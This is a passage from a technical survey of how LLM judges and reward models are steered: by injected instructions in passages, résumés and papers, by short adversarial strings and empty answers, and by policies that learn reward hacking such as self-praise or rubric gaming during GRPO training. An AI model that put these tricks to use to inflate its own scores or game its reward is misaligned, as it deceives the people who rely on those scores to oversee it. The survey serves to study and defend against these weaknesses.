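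The relevance labels that search engines use can depend heavily on the wording and language of the added text. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (July 2026) tested two open models on search queries and passages that people had labelled. They added either the words of the query or an instruction to the judge, in one of eight languages. The table gives the false-positive rates, where a false positive is a label that overestimates the passage's relevance.

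| Language of the added text | GPT-OSS-20B, query words | GPT-OSS-20B, instruction | Qwen3-32B, query words | Qwen3-32B, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 22% | 22% | 26% | 26% |
| English | 27% | 69% | 38% | 54% |
| Russian | 30% | 38% | 35% | 62% |
| Vietnamese | 31% | 28% | 36% | 54% |
| Hebrew | 27% | 28% | 34% | 51% |
| Arabic | 28% | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Thai | 30% | 22% | 35% | 43% |
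| Swahili | 26% | 18% | 30% | 35% |
| Irish | 25% | 21% | 31% | 31% |

Query words raised the false-positive rate in every language, by 3 to 12 percentage points. The effect of instructions varied much more. An English instruction more than tripled GPT-OSS-20B's rate, while a Swahili one lowered it.

False negatives, where the judge underestimates relevance, moved in the opposite direction. They fell from 3% to 0% for both models with the English instruction, as they would if the cutoff were lowered. For GPT-OSS-20B, they rose from 3% to 6% with the Swahili instruction.

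The size of the smaller effects is uncertain because the paper also gives lower baselines, 19% for GPT-OSS-20B and 23% for Qwen3-32B. With those baselines, each increase is 3 points larger, and the Irish instruction raises GPT-OSS-20B's rate instead of lowering it. The large effects are large with either baseline.

Suppose one in ten of a search engine's passages is relevant, and these rates apply separately to the relevant and irrelevant passages. With GPT-OSS-20B and no added text, about 33% of the passages labelled relevant would actually be relevant. If every passage carried the English instruction, that share would fall to 14%.

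How successful an attack appears can depend on the cutoff. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) inserted sentences into passages that GPT-4o then labelled. More than 90% of attempts succeeded when a label of 2 or higher was enough, but only 30 to 60% did when the label had to be 3.

### Résumés, web pages and content rules

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked four open models for shortlist decisions and for scores from 0 to 100 on the same 210 résumés. The score cutoff that best reproduced each model's own decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An employer who switched models but kept the old cutoff could therefore shortlist quite different people.

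A score can also change a lot without changing the decision. MiniMax-M3 gave one software engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average to 59.5, still above the model's implied cutoff of 53, and the model shortlisted every version. An employer who checked only shortlist decisions for signs of steering could miss a shift of the same size. But steering did change decisions too, and without protection, three of the four models often followed requests embedded in résumés.

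AI developers use small classifiers to choose web pages for training data. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model restyle 100,000 web pages as Wikipedia articles while keeping the information the same. Three classifiers then rated both versions for educational value from 0 to 5. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6, still far below the usual cutoff of 3, but about 5 to 7% of the pages newly passed it, depending on the classifier. FineWeb-Edu had the smallest average shift but did worst at a cutoff of 4, where it let through about 1% of the restyled pages. Some of the increase may be legitimate, since the rewriting could have made pages clearer or changed their content.

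*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested content labels by moving the cutoff instead of changing the text. It gave four judges a more lenient rubric for deciding whether content was unsafe. Labels changed more often for ambiguous items than for clear ones, by 3 to 20 percentage points, as one would expect if ambiguous items lay closer to the cutoff. But labels also changed for between 30% and 68% of the clear items, so the new rubric must have moved the cutoff a long way.

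### Errors passed from one stage to the next

Many pipelines have several stages, and a wrong verdict at one stage can enter the prompt at the next. In a system that revises a text until it passes, each rejection is added to the record in the judge's next prompt. Suppose GPT-4.1 would pass a text half the time without a record, and the revisions do not improve the text. The first round has no record, so the text fails it 50% of the time. If the record then lowers its chance of passing by 14.4 percentage points, the text fails each later round 64.4% of the time. It fails all of the first four rounds 13% of the time, compared with 6% if the prompts left out the record.

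Labels can have the same effect. In the compliance test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 corrected about half as many of the earlier classifier's errors when it saw the wrong labels.

Errors at an earlier stage make later errors more likely, but they may not cause most of them. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, traced errors through the pipeline that produced its data. In one part, the later stage's error rate was 31% when the earlier output was sound and 47% when it was faulty. Yet faulty earlier outputs accounted for only about 16% of the later errors, measured in words, because most earlier outputs were sound.

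A check at the end of a pipeline may be too late to catch earlier errors. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied pipelines in which one model gathers information, others analyse it and write it up, and a final one reviews the result. Without a check, 60.7% of false claims survived to the end. A final check lowered this only to 58.4%, because the earlier stages had removed the information needed to verify the claims. The study concerned factual errors, but a stage that receives only a steered score, without the judged text, also lacks the information needed to check it.

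A filter meant to protect the judge can also introduce errors. Vo and colleagues tried one that uses a language model to remove suspicious text, and found that it sometimes deleted or altered legitimate parts of a passage, so the judge labelled a damaged text.

A language model's scoring errors can also pass to the classifiers that select educational web pages, because those classifiers learn from its scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to score 100 documents with the same criteria, and the human scores were 0.77 points lower on average than the language model's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed a lot after restyling, so the typical gap may be smaller.

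Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three judges is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. For judges from the same model family, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) assumes an error correlation of 0.6 as a plausible worst case. In a simple model where the judges share one verdict 60% of the time and otherwise decide independently, the majority is wrong 7.1% of the time. If the judges instead work in stages, and an error at any stage makes the final result wrong, three stages with independent errors give a wrong result 27% of the time. The review recommends no more than three stages in healthcare.

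Real judges can share even more of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a decision model called Jev was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three language models matched Jev's answer in 82 of them. Some of the reference labels may be wrong, though, and good judges would also agree with one another in those cases.

### Does human review catch the error?

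If human reviewers examine only the texts that pass a threshold, they can catch wrong acceptances but not wrong rejections. The Agents4Science conference, where AI systems wrote and reviewed the papers, used such a threshold in 2025. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that three language models rated 253 papers from 1 to 6, and that the 79 papers averaging at least 4.0 went to human experts. The organisers accepted 48 of these after considering both the AI and human reviews. The other 174 papers, which scored lower, got no human review, so an error that pushed a good paper below 4.0 would have gone unnoticed.

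The experts did not see the AI reviews, which kept their judgment independent. This mattered because Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more generous than the other two models. Its ratings of the 79 papers differed from the experts' by 2.73 points on average, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5 and 1.09 for Claude Sonnet 4. With three reviewers, steering one rating up by 3 points raises the average by 1 point. A separate automated check found two papers that tried to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the conference accepted neither.

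People who see an AI's recommendation often follow it. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time, but chose equally across groups without AI advice. The experiment tested biased recommendations rather than ones steered by text in the input, but a reviewer who sees only the recommendation cannot tell the difference.

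A steered rating can also look unusually trustworthy. When abstracts were reworded in certain ways, the AI reviewer's repeated ratings of the same paper agreed more closely. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews* warns that editors may take this agreement as a sign of confidence, when they might have questioned more varied ratings.

The human reviewer may also be using a language model, and could then repeat the first judge's error. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) estimated that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 were written with AI assistance. When an assisted and an unassisted review gave the same paper different scores, the assisted score was higher in 53.4% of pairs.

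Reading the judge's reasons is not a reliable substitute for reading the text. Roy and colleagues examined 93 decisions that had changed in the direction requested by an unauthorised user or an instruction in a résumé, and found new problems in the judge's justification for all of them. In one example, the judge changed its assessment of a missing qualification from "not met" to "met", so its reasons supported the wrong decision. In another, it rejected a candidate but gave reasons for shortlisting them, a contradiction that a careful reviewer could notice without opening the résumé.

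## Are reward models steered, and does training find their weak points?

Training can find a weakness in the judge even if nobody planted it or knows it exists. A language model in training produces thousands of answers, and the score for each one changes the model a little. If the judge overrates a certain kind of answer and the model happens to produce one, training makes that kind more common. A student who submits an essay once, by contrast, benefits from a weakness in the judge only by already knowing about it.

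Researchers call the model in training the policy. Reward hacking occurs when the policy's rewards rise but its work gets no better. Many experiments on reward hacking use a training method called GRPO, in which the policy writes a group of answers to the same question and a judge gives each answer a reward R. The software then computes an advantage for each answer:

A = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

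Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model writes eight wrong answers to a hard maths problem, and the judge accepts one. That answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so its advantage is about 2.5. On an easy problem where the judge accepts six of the eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of only about 0.5. One mistaken reward on a hard problem can therefore affect the model more than several deserved rewards on an easy one.

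Repeated selection can exploit a judge even if no model's weights change, as in the experiment with reworded abstracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that kept revising another model's prompt to raise that model's scores. The judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, and the optimizer arrived at a prompt that wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of those keywords.

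### Why bias matters more than noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

J = r + B + ε

where r is the true quality of the answer, B is the effect of the judge's biases, and ε is noise. In these terms, reward hacking means that B rises during training while r stays the same or falls. Noise varies from one scoring to the next, so it largely averages out over thousands of answers. A bias depends on some feature of the text, and the policy can learn to reproduce that feature.

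*Checking the Checkers* (2026) works out the effect of judge errors when the reward is either 1 or 0. If the judge accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, a correct answer receives an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one receives ρ⁺. The difference is 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With error rates of 20% and 10%, correct answers still receive 0.7 more than wrong ones on average, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

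This works if the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Suppose instead that it rejects almost every wrong answer but always accepts an empty one. Its measured false-positive rate could be close to zero, because models rarely give empty answers before training. Yet an empty answer would score as high as a correct one and be far easier to write.

Researchers disagree about how much training itself contributes to reward hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites one study in which error rates of up to 20% lowered performance by less than one point. It cites another suggesting that the wrong answers accepted from a trained model were ones it already gave before training. On that view, training only filters what the model already does. But an update made for one question also changes the model's answers to others, and *Wrong the Same Way* finds that this can both suppress and amplify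 hacking. Its rewards came from programs that check answers, so the balance between these effects may differ when language models are the judges.

### Near-empty answers that earned rewards

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early clear case of a policy exploiting a judge. The researchers were training a model to answer questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched. During one run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had learned to write a phrase that announces a solution and then stop, and the judge kept accepting these phrases as correct.

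The researchers then gave ten near-empty answers, such as punctuation marks and opening phrases, to a range of judges. The table shows how often the judges accepted them across five sets of questions. The last column gives the rate for the most successful answer on the set where it worked best.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
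| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, because on normal answers Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a kappa of 0.88. Omni-Judge and General-Verifier also failed, even though developers trained them specifically to check answers.

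One possible explanation is that the judge solves the problem itself and credits the policy with the solution. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on school arithmetic problems fell from 87.6% to zero. But on a set of open-ended questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Asking the judge to reason in writing and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average false-positive rate to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Further training worked much better. The researchers kept only the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to the training data for a new judge, which had an average false-positive rate of 0.1%.

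### Replacing a wrong answer and adding to one

At temperature 0, a yes-or-no verdict depends on whether the difference between two logits is positive or negative:

F = z(no) − z(yes)

If the logits are 7 for "no" and 5 for "yes", F is 2 and the judge rejects the answer. Any text that lowers F by more than 2 reverses the verdict, even if the text is unrelated to the question.

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) collected short strings with this effect that a language model might plausibly write. They tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions, replacing the whole answer with a string. The false-positive rate was above 90% in 22 of the 24 pairings of judge and question set.

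That figure counts a question as a failure if any string in a large pool fools the judge. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the full pool of 936 strings produced a failure rate of 99.85%, while the most effective single string produced 32.7%. A policy that settled on one string would therefore be rewarded on far fewer than 99.85% of questions.

The strings were also much less effective when added to the end of a wrong answer than when they replaced it. The table compares the two tests, averaged over the four question sets.

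| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |

Without a string, the judges accepted at most 2% of the wrong answers. A visible wrong answer probably helps the judge by giving it something to compare with the reference. Part of the drop occurs because the second test used smaller pools of strings for the general-purpose judges.

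The strings also raised the scores of a reward model that grades from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues found the strings with a small Llama model and inserted them into answers that people had judged the worse of a pair. The reward model, a much larger Llama model, gave these answers an average score of 2.68 without the strings and 4.16 with them. The share scoring at least 4 rose from 37.7% to 80.9%. These results are for the best string of each length, so a typical string would raise scores less. They also come from a single reward model, which overrated more than a third of the answers even without the strings.

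### Does a policy find these weaknesses by itself?

To test whether training finds a judge's weak points, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 500 MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. They gave the model none of their strings. Each run produced 8,000 answers, and they counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of them. Five of the ten runs with the original judge collapsed. None of the ten runs with a hardened judge, which had first been fine-tuned on examples that included the strings, collapsed. On school arithmetic, three of ten runs collapsed with the original judge and none with the hardened one.

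Across the 20 runs with the original judge, 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty, an even simpler exploit than the strings. In one MATH run, the policy wrote coherent solutions for the first 150 steps, then shorter and shorter ones, and by step 170 it was writing nothing. The worst arithmetic run had 5,629 false positives among its 8,000 answers, but the median run had 86, so luck seems to play a large part in whether a policy finds the weakness.

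A more capable policy relied less on the judge's mistakes. Three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy on MATH produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold for a collapse. About 85% of the accepted answers were correct.

The tests with fixed strings predicted poorly which judges would fail in training. General-Verifier looked very resistant, with false-positive rates below 4% on all four sets of questions, but all five training runs that used it collapsed. When an answer broke off before reaching a result, the judge often made up a result in its own reasoning and approved the answer. Omni-Judge had done worst when strings followed a wrong answer, but the policy never exploited it because it never wrote the strings that fool that judge.

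### Which weakness comes first?

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this observation into a prediction. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it. They call the expected number of rewarded examples per training step the exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

Here N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of answers in which the policy uses the trick before training, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that trick. Suppose the policy generates 256 answers per step. A trick that appears in 2% of answers and produces a false positive 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. A trick that appears in 1% of answers and works 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the policy should learn the first trick sooner even though it works less often.

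The researchers tested this with seven judges and 14 tricks, each a kind of worthless answer. Because the policy almost never used these tricks initially, they first fine-tuned it on data that contained some. Exploitation then occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone would have identified that trick in only 6 of these runs, and the policy's starting habits alone in only 2. In six further runs with two planted tricks each, exposure correctly identified the first trick exploited every time.

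All 12 cases involved hard problems, which fits the way GRPO calculates advantages. Of two related judges, the more accurate one was easier to exploit because it accepted near-empty answers far more often. It graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the judge it was built from, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the other judge in one.

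Exposure predicts only which weakness a policy exploits first. In several runs, the policy later switched to a trick that fooled the judge more often. Training can also fail to find a weakness, at least for a while. In control runs without planted examples, Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation within 300 steps. The policy trained by Li and colleagues learned to give empty answers without planted examples, but it was smaller, was scored by a different judge and had a much higher learning rate. Any of these could explain the difference.

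### Adding a known bias to the reward

Researchers can't easily tell whether a rising score from an ordinary judge reflects better answers or a bias, because nobody knows the answers' true quality. Wang and colleagues built a training environment called CHERRL, in which they add the bias themselves. One judge gives each answer a clean score from 0 to 1. A second judge checks for a chosen feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if it is present. The policy receives only the combined reward, but the researchers can track both parts.

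They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with four possible features: certain words, a fixed layout, phrases of good wishes, and self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. The table shows the training step at which exploitation began, defined by a gap between the two rewards and a rise in the feature among high-scoring answers. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in good answers.

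| Task | Rewarded feature | Start of exploitation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Good wishes | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |

Self-praise took longest to emerge. It appeared less often in good answers, so rewards for good work tended to discourage it at first. Good wishes and certain words were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, and the policy picked them up much sooner. This pattern is tentative because there were only six runs, but it suggests that a short training run can look clean because it ends before exploitation starts. Exploitation also started sooner when the bonus was larger. For certain words in health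 answers, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

Once exploitation began, the combined reward kept rising while the clean reward stalled or fell. The damage also showed on benchmarks that were not used to score the training data, namely IFBench, which tests how well a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which tests its answers to health questions.

| Model | IFBench, after training on instructions | HealthBench, after training on health questions |
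|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained on the clean reward | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The models that learned self-praise ended up worse than before training, but this decline did not always show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a language model compares answers. The self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5, while the one trained on the clean reward scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge gives higher scores to some of the same features. If so, a developer who relied on the benchmark would have chosen the worse model.

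Exploitation is easier to detect by comparing answers from different stages of training than by reading each stage on its own. A monitor that examined sampled answers from each stage separately missed it in three of the six runs. An agent that compared early and late answers found it in all six, and in five of them estimated when it began to within 16 steps.

The experiment shows how a policy responds to a large bias, but not how large such biases are in real judges. Claims of correctness make some judges accept wrong programs more often, so a bonus for self-praise is plausible. The clean score also came from a language model, and in a small check it differed from human scores by about 0.1 on average.

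### Exploiting a rubric

The reward can also come from a rubric, as the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used such rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, but its grades were not used in training.

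With the weak judge, rewards rose sharply while the panel's scores soon levelled off. The researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge considered newly satisfied since the previous check. At first, all three panel members rejected 39% of these in medicine and 63% in science. By the end of training, they rejected 65% and 75%, as the policy increasingly learned to produce responses that the judge wrongly credited.

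The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the new credits that the stronger judge gave, and the share did not grow. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

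A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained model with the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about 1 point, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

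The rubrics' weighting may explain why. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, warnings and formatting, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. Listing the facts a good medical answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone. The trained model wrote longer answers with more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link as a correlation and did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric. They also ran each configuration only once, and no doctors compared the answers, so the judgment that quality fell comes only from language models.

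### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divergence, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an outside check. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much per token, so developers tend to use the cheaper judge for training. On difficult medical questions, the training judge's score for Qwen3-8B rose to 72%, while Sonnet's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

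A constant difference in strictness between the judges could not produce this pattern, because it would only shift one curve up or down, not make it fall while the other rose. The late answers also looked hacked, since many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

To counter this, the researchers ignore a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They score all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable. A template that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing extra when that criterion is left out, while a generally good answer scores well on almost any selection of criteria.

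Dropping half the criteria raised Sonnet's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions. Dropping 60% made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate good answers from bad ones also did worse than making no change.

Similar criteria can undermine the method. If two criteria measure the same thing and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, both are missing on only 25% of steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together, which improved the results further.

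Random dropping slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On the science questions, Sonnet's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropping and 21.5 points without it. The peaks were nearly the same, at 31.5% and 31.2% on the medical questions, so a developer who could recognise the peak would do about as well by stopping there.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to recognise it without using a stronger judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training judge's scores kept rising almost to the end.

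## Do token probabilities give a score that is harder to steer?

Steering can affect the expected score as well as a single written digit, because it changes the logits that both come from. The expected score uses the probabilities of all the marks, so it almost equals the average mark a judge would write if it graded the same essay thousands of times at temperature 1. It therefore removes the noise of individual gradings but keeps any bias.

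### Fewer ties and finer rankings

Developers use expected scores mainly because written ratings produce many ties. Girrbach and colleagues compared judges' written ratings on a five-point scale with GPT-4's preferences. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and rated both answers the same in 42.5%. Across ten benchmarks, Llama 3.3 70B's expected scores picked the preferred answer 80% of the time, compared with 76% for its written ratings on a ten-point scale with ties broken at random. But switching to expected scores lowered Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 74% to 64%.

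Ties cause the most trouble when a judge has to find the best of many answers. Subramanian had judges score 16 answers to each question. On a scale of 1 to 6, an average of 10 to 15 answers tied for the top score, depending on the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 picked a correct answer 67% of the time on that scale and 91% of the time on a scale of 1 to 100, so a finer scale can help even without token probabilities. But it doesn't always help. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o tied in 17% of pairs on a nine-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale.

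### Consistency and resistance

In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues tried to make a judge's scores agree with its direct comparisons. They ask the judge for a score on a 100-point scale, compute the expected score and convert it to a five-point scale. They count a conflict when the answer with the higher score does not win the direct comparison, or when the scores tie but the comparison has a winner. The table shows the share of pairs in conflict.

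| Judge | Written score | Simple expected score | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

Most of the improvement comes from using an expected score at all. Some of the improvement follows from how a conflict is defined, because expected scores rarely tie. Even breaking ties at random would remove about half of the conflicts in which the scores tie but the comparison has a clear winner, although it would create new conflicts where the comparison was also a tie.

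None of these tests added steering text. A judge can be very consistent and still easy to steer. For example, if a sentence at the end of an essay raised the essay's score and also made it win every comparison, the score and the comparisons would agree perfectly.

### GPT-4.1's probabilities with an earlier score in the prompt

The probabilities that Kapetanovic and colleagues recorded for one piece of creative writing show how an anchor affects the expected score. With a low earlier score and the rest of the revision record in the prompt, GPT-4.1's probability of "4" as the first digit rose from 0.074 to about 1.000. The expected scores from the first digit are:

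Without the record: 5 × 0.926 + 4 × 0.074 = 4.926

With the record: 4 × 1.000 = 4.000

The expected score fell by 0.926, so using the probabilities gave no protection here. The average written score fell less, from 5.00 to 4.358, because the written scores included decimals, which the first digit's probabilities don't capture.

A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, shows the opposite error. Its written score for the same piece fell by 0.120, while the probability of "4" fell only from 0.995 to 0.977. Even if all the lost probability had gone to "0", the expected first digit would have dropped by less than 0.08, so at least part of the shift must have been in the decimals.

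A correct calculation has to multiply the probabilities along each possible score:

P(4.3) = P("4") × P("." after "4") × P("3" after "4.")

Asking for whole numbers on a short scale avoids the problem. The researchers chose this piece because it showed a strong effect, so the size of GPT-4.1's shift is not typical. The written scores and probabilities from the two larger Llama models hardly changed.

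### How a small push affects each score

Some algebra shows when the two kinds of score respond differently. If added words raise the logit of mark k by a small amount δ, the expected score E changes by approximately

ΔE ≈ δ · P(k) · (k − E)

The student's essay on cars has an expected score of 4.10 and a probability of 0.30 for "5", so the expected score rises by about 0.27 for each unit added to the logit of "5". Adding 0.3 to the logit raises the expected score to 4.19 and leaves the written mark at 4. Adding 0.6 raises the expected score to 4.28, but it also makes "5" the most probable token, so the written mark rises to 5. At temperature 0, the written mark stays at 4 until the addition reaches about 0.51, then rises by a full point, far more than the expected score does.

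Whether this makes expected scores safer depends on how they are used. In a ranking, a rise of 0.09 could move the essay above several others with nearly equal scores, whereas written marks would have left them all tied at 4. If the school sets a pass mark of 4.0, the result jumps from fail to pass at that point, whichever score it uses.

The school could smooth that jump by failing essays with an expected score below 3.8, passing those above 4.2 and sending the rest to a teacher. A shift smaller than 0.4 could then never turn a fail directly into a pass.

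In training, the finer scale could make matters worse, because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward within a group. Suppose the reward is the probability the judge assigns to "yes", and eight wrong answers each get 0.02. If a trick raises one of them to 0.30, its advantage is about 2.5, the same as if the judge had accepted that answer and rejected the others. With written verdicts at temperature 0, all eight would get a reward of 0, so training would not reinforce the trick. Girrbach and colleagues recommend latent scores for uses that include GRPO, but leave the scores' robustness to reward hacking for future research.

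Probabilities are more clearly useful for testing a judge. An experimenter using written marks at temperature 1 would need about 1,100 gradings of each version of the essay to measure the rise of 0.09 with a standard error of 0.03. With probabilities, one call per version is enough or nearly enough. Subramanian sent identical requests twice to five commercial models that return probabilities. One gave the same numbers both times, but another's differed by 0.039 on average and 0.111 at most, so a second clean run is still worthwhile.

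Expected scores work best when the judge gives its score immediately, because written reasoning narrows the distribution over possible scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that removing the reasoning raised the accuracy of expected scores by an average of 6.5 percentage points on one benchmark, compared with 1.4 points for written marks.

### Tests with steering text

No published experiment seems to compare written and expected scores from the same judge on the same steered texts. There is good evidence, though, that steering moves expected scores. Anchors shifted the expected answers of all four models in the slot-machine experiment by Owusu and colleagues, and the attacks that Raina and colleagues published in 2024 succeeded against expected scores from open models.

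The closest comparison comes from Subramanian's tests of decision models. One of these, Kev-4B, scored each answer from 1 to 6, while Qwen3.5-4B, built on the same base model, wrote its verdicts. A note to the evaluator, added to the worse answer, reversed 33.0% of Kev-4B's correct verdicts and 77.3% of Qwen3.5-4B's. A fake system message reversed 9.5% and 42.8%, respectively.

The probabilities may not explain this difference. Kev-4B was also trained differently, and it scored the answers separately, while Qwen3.5-4B compared them. A simple claim to be correct still reversed 25.3% of Kev-4B's verdicts.

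Accurate probabilities on ordinary texts don't guarantee that a judge will resist text written to mislead it, either. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Jev 1.14 had the smallest calibration error of all the judges Subramanian measured, 0.019, yet the note reversed 23.3% of its correct verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 had a larger error, 0.087, but the note reversed only 0.4% of its correct verdicts.

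### Can an unusual distribution expose a steered text?

Low confidence is a useful warning of ordinary mistakes. Subramanian sent Claude Opus 5.5 the 17% of cases in which the decision model pplx-decider had the lowest confidence, and the combined system was as accurate as Opus alone on one benchmark.

However, steering can make a judge more confident. The probability of GPT-4.1's most likely digit rose from 0.926 to about 1.000 when the prompt included the earlier score. The instruction at the end of the essay on cars also raised the highest digit probability, from 0.50 to 0.76. A check that flags uncertain scores would miss both cases.

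A push that only partly succeeds may be easier to detect. The table gives illustrative figures for a weak essay that the judge would otherwise almost certainly score 3, when the logit of "5" is pushed up by different amounts.

| Push | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Written mark | Expected score | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 3 | 3.06 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 3 | 3.74 | 3 |
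| 7 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 5 | 4.84 | 3 |

With a push of 4, the judge splits most of its probability between scores of 3 and 5 and puts almost none on 4, which would be odd for an ordinary essay. With a push of 7, the distribution looks much like the one for an excellent essay.

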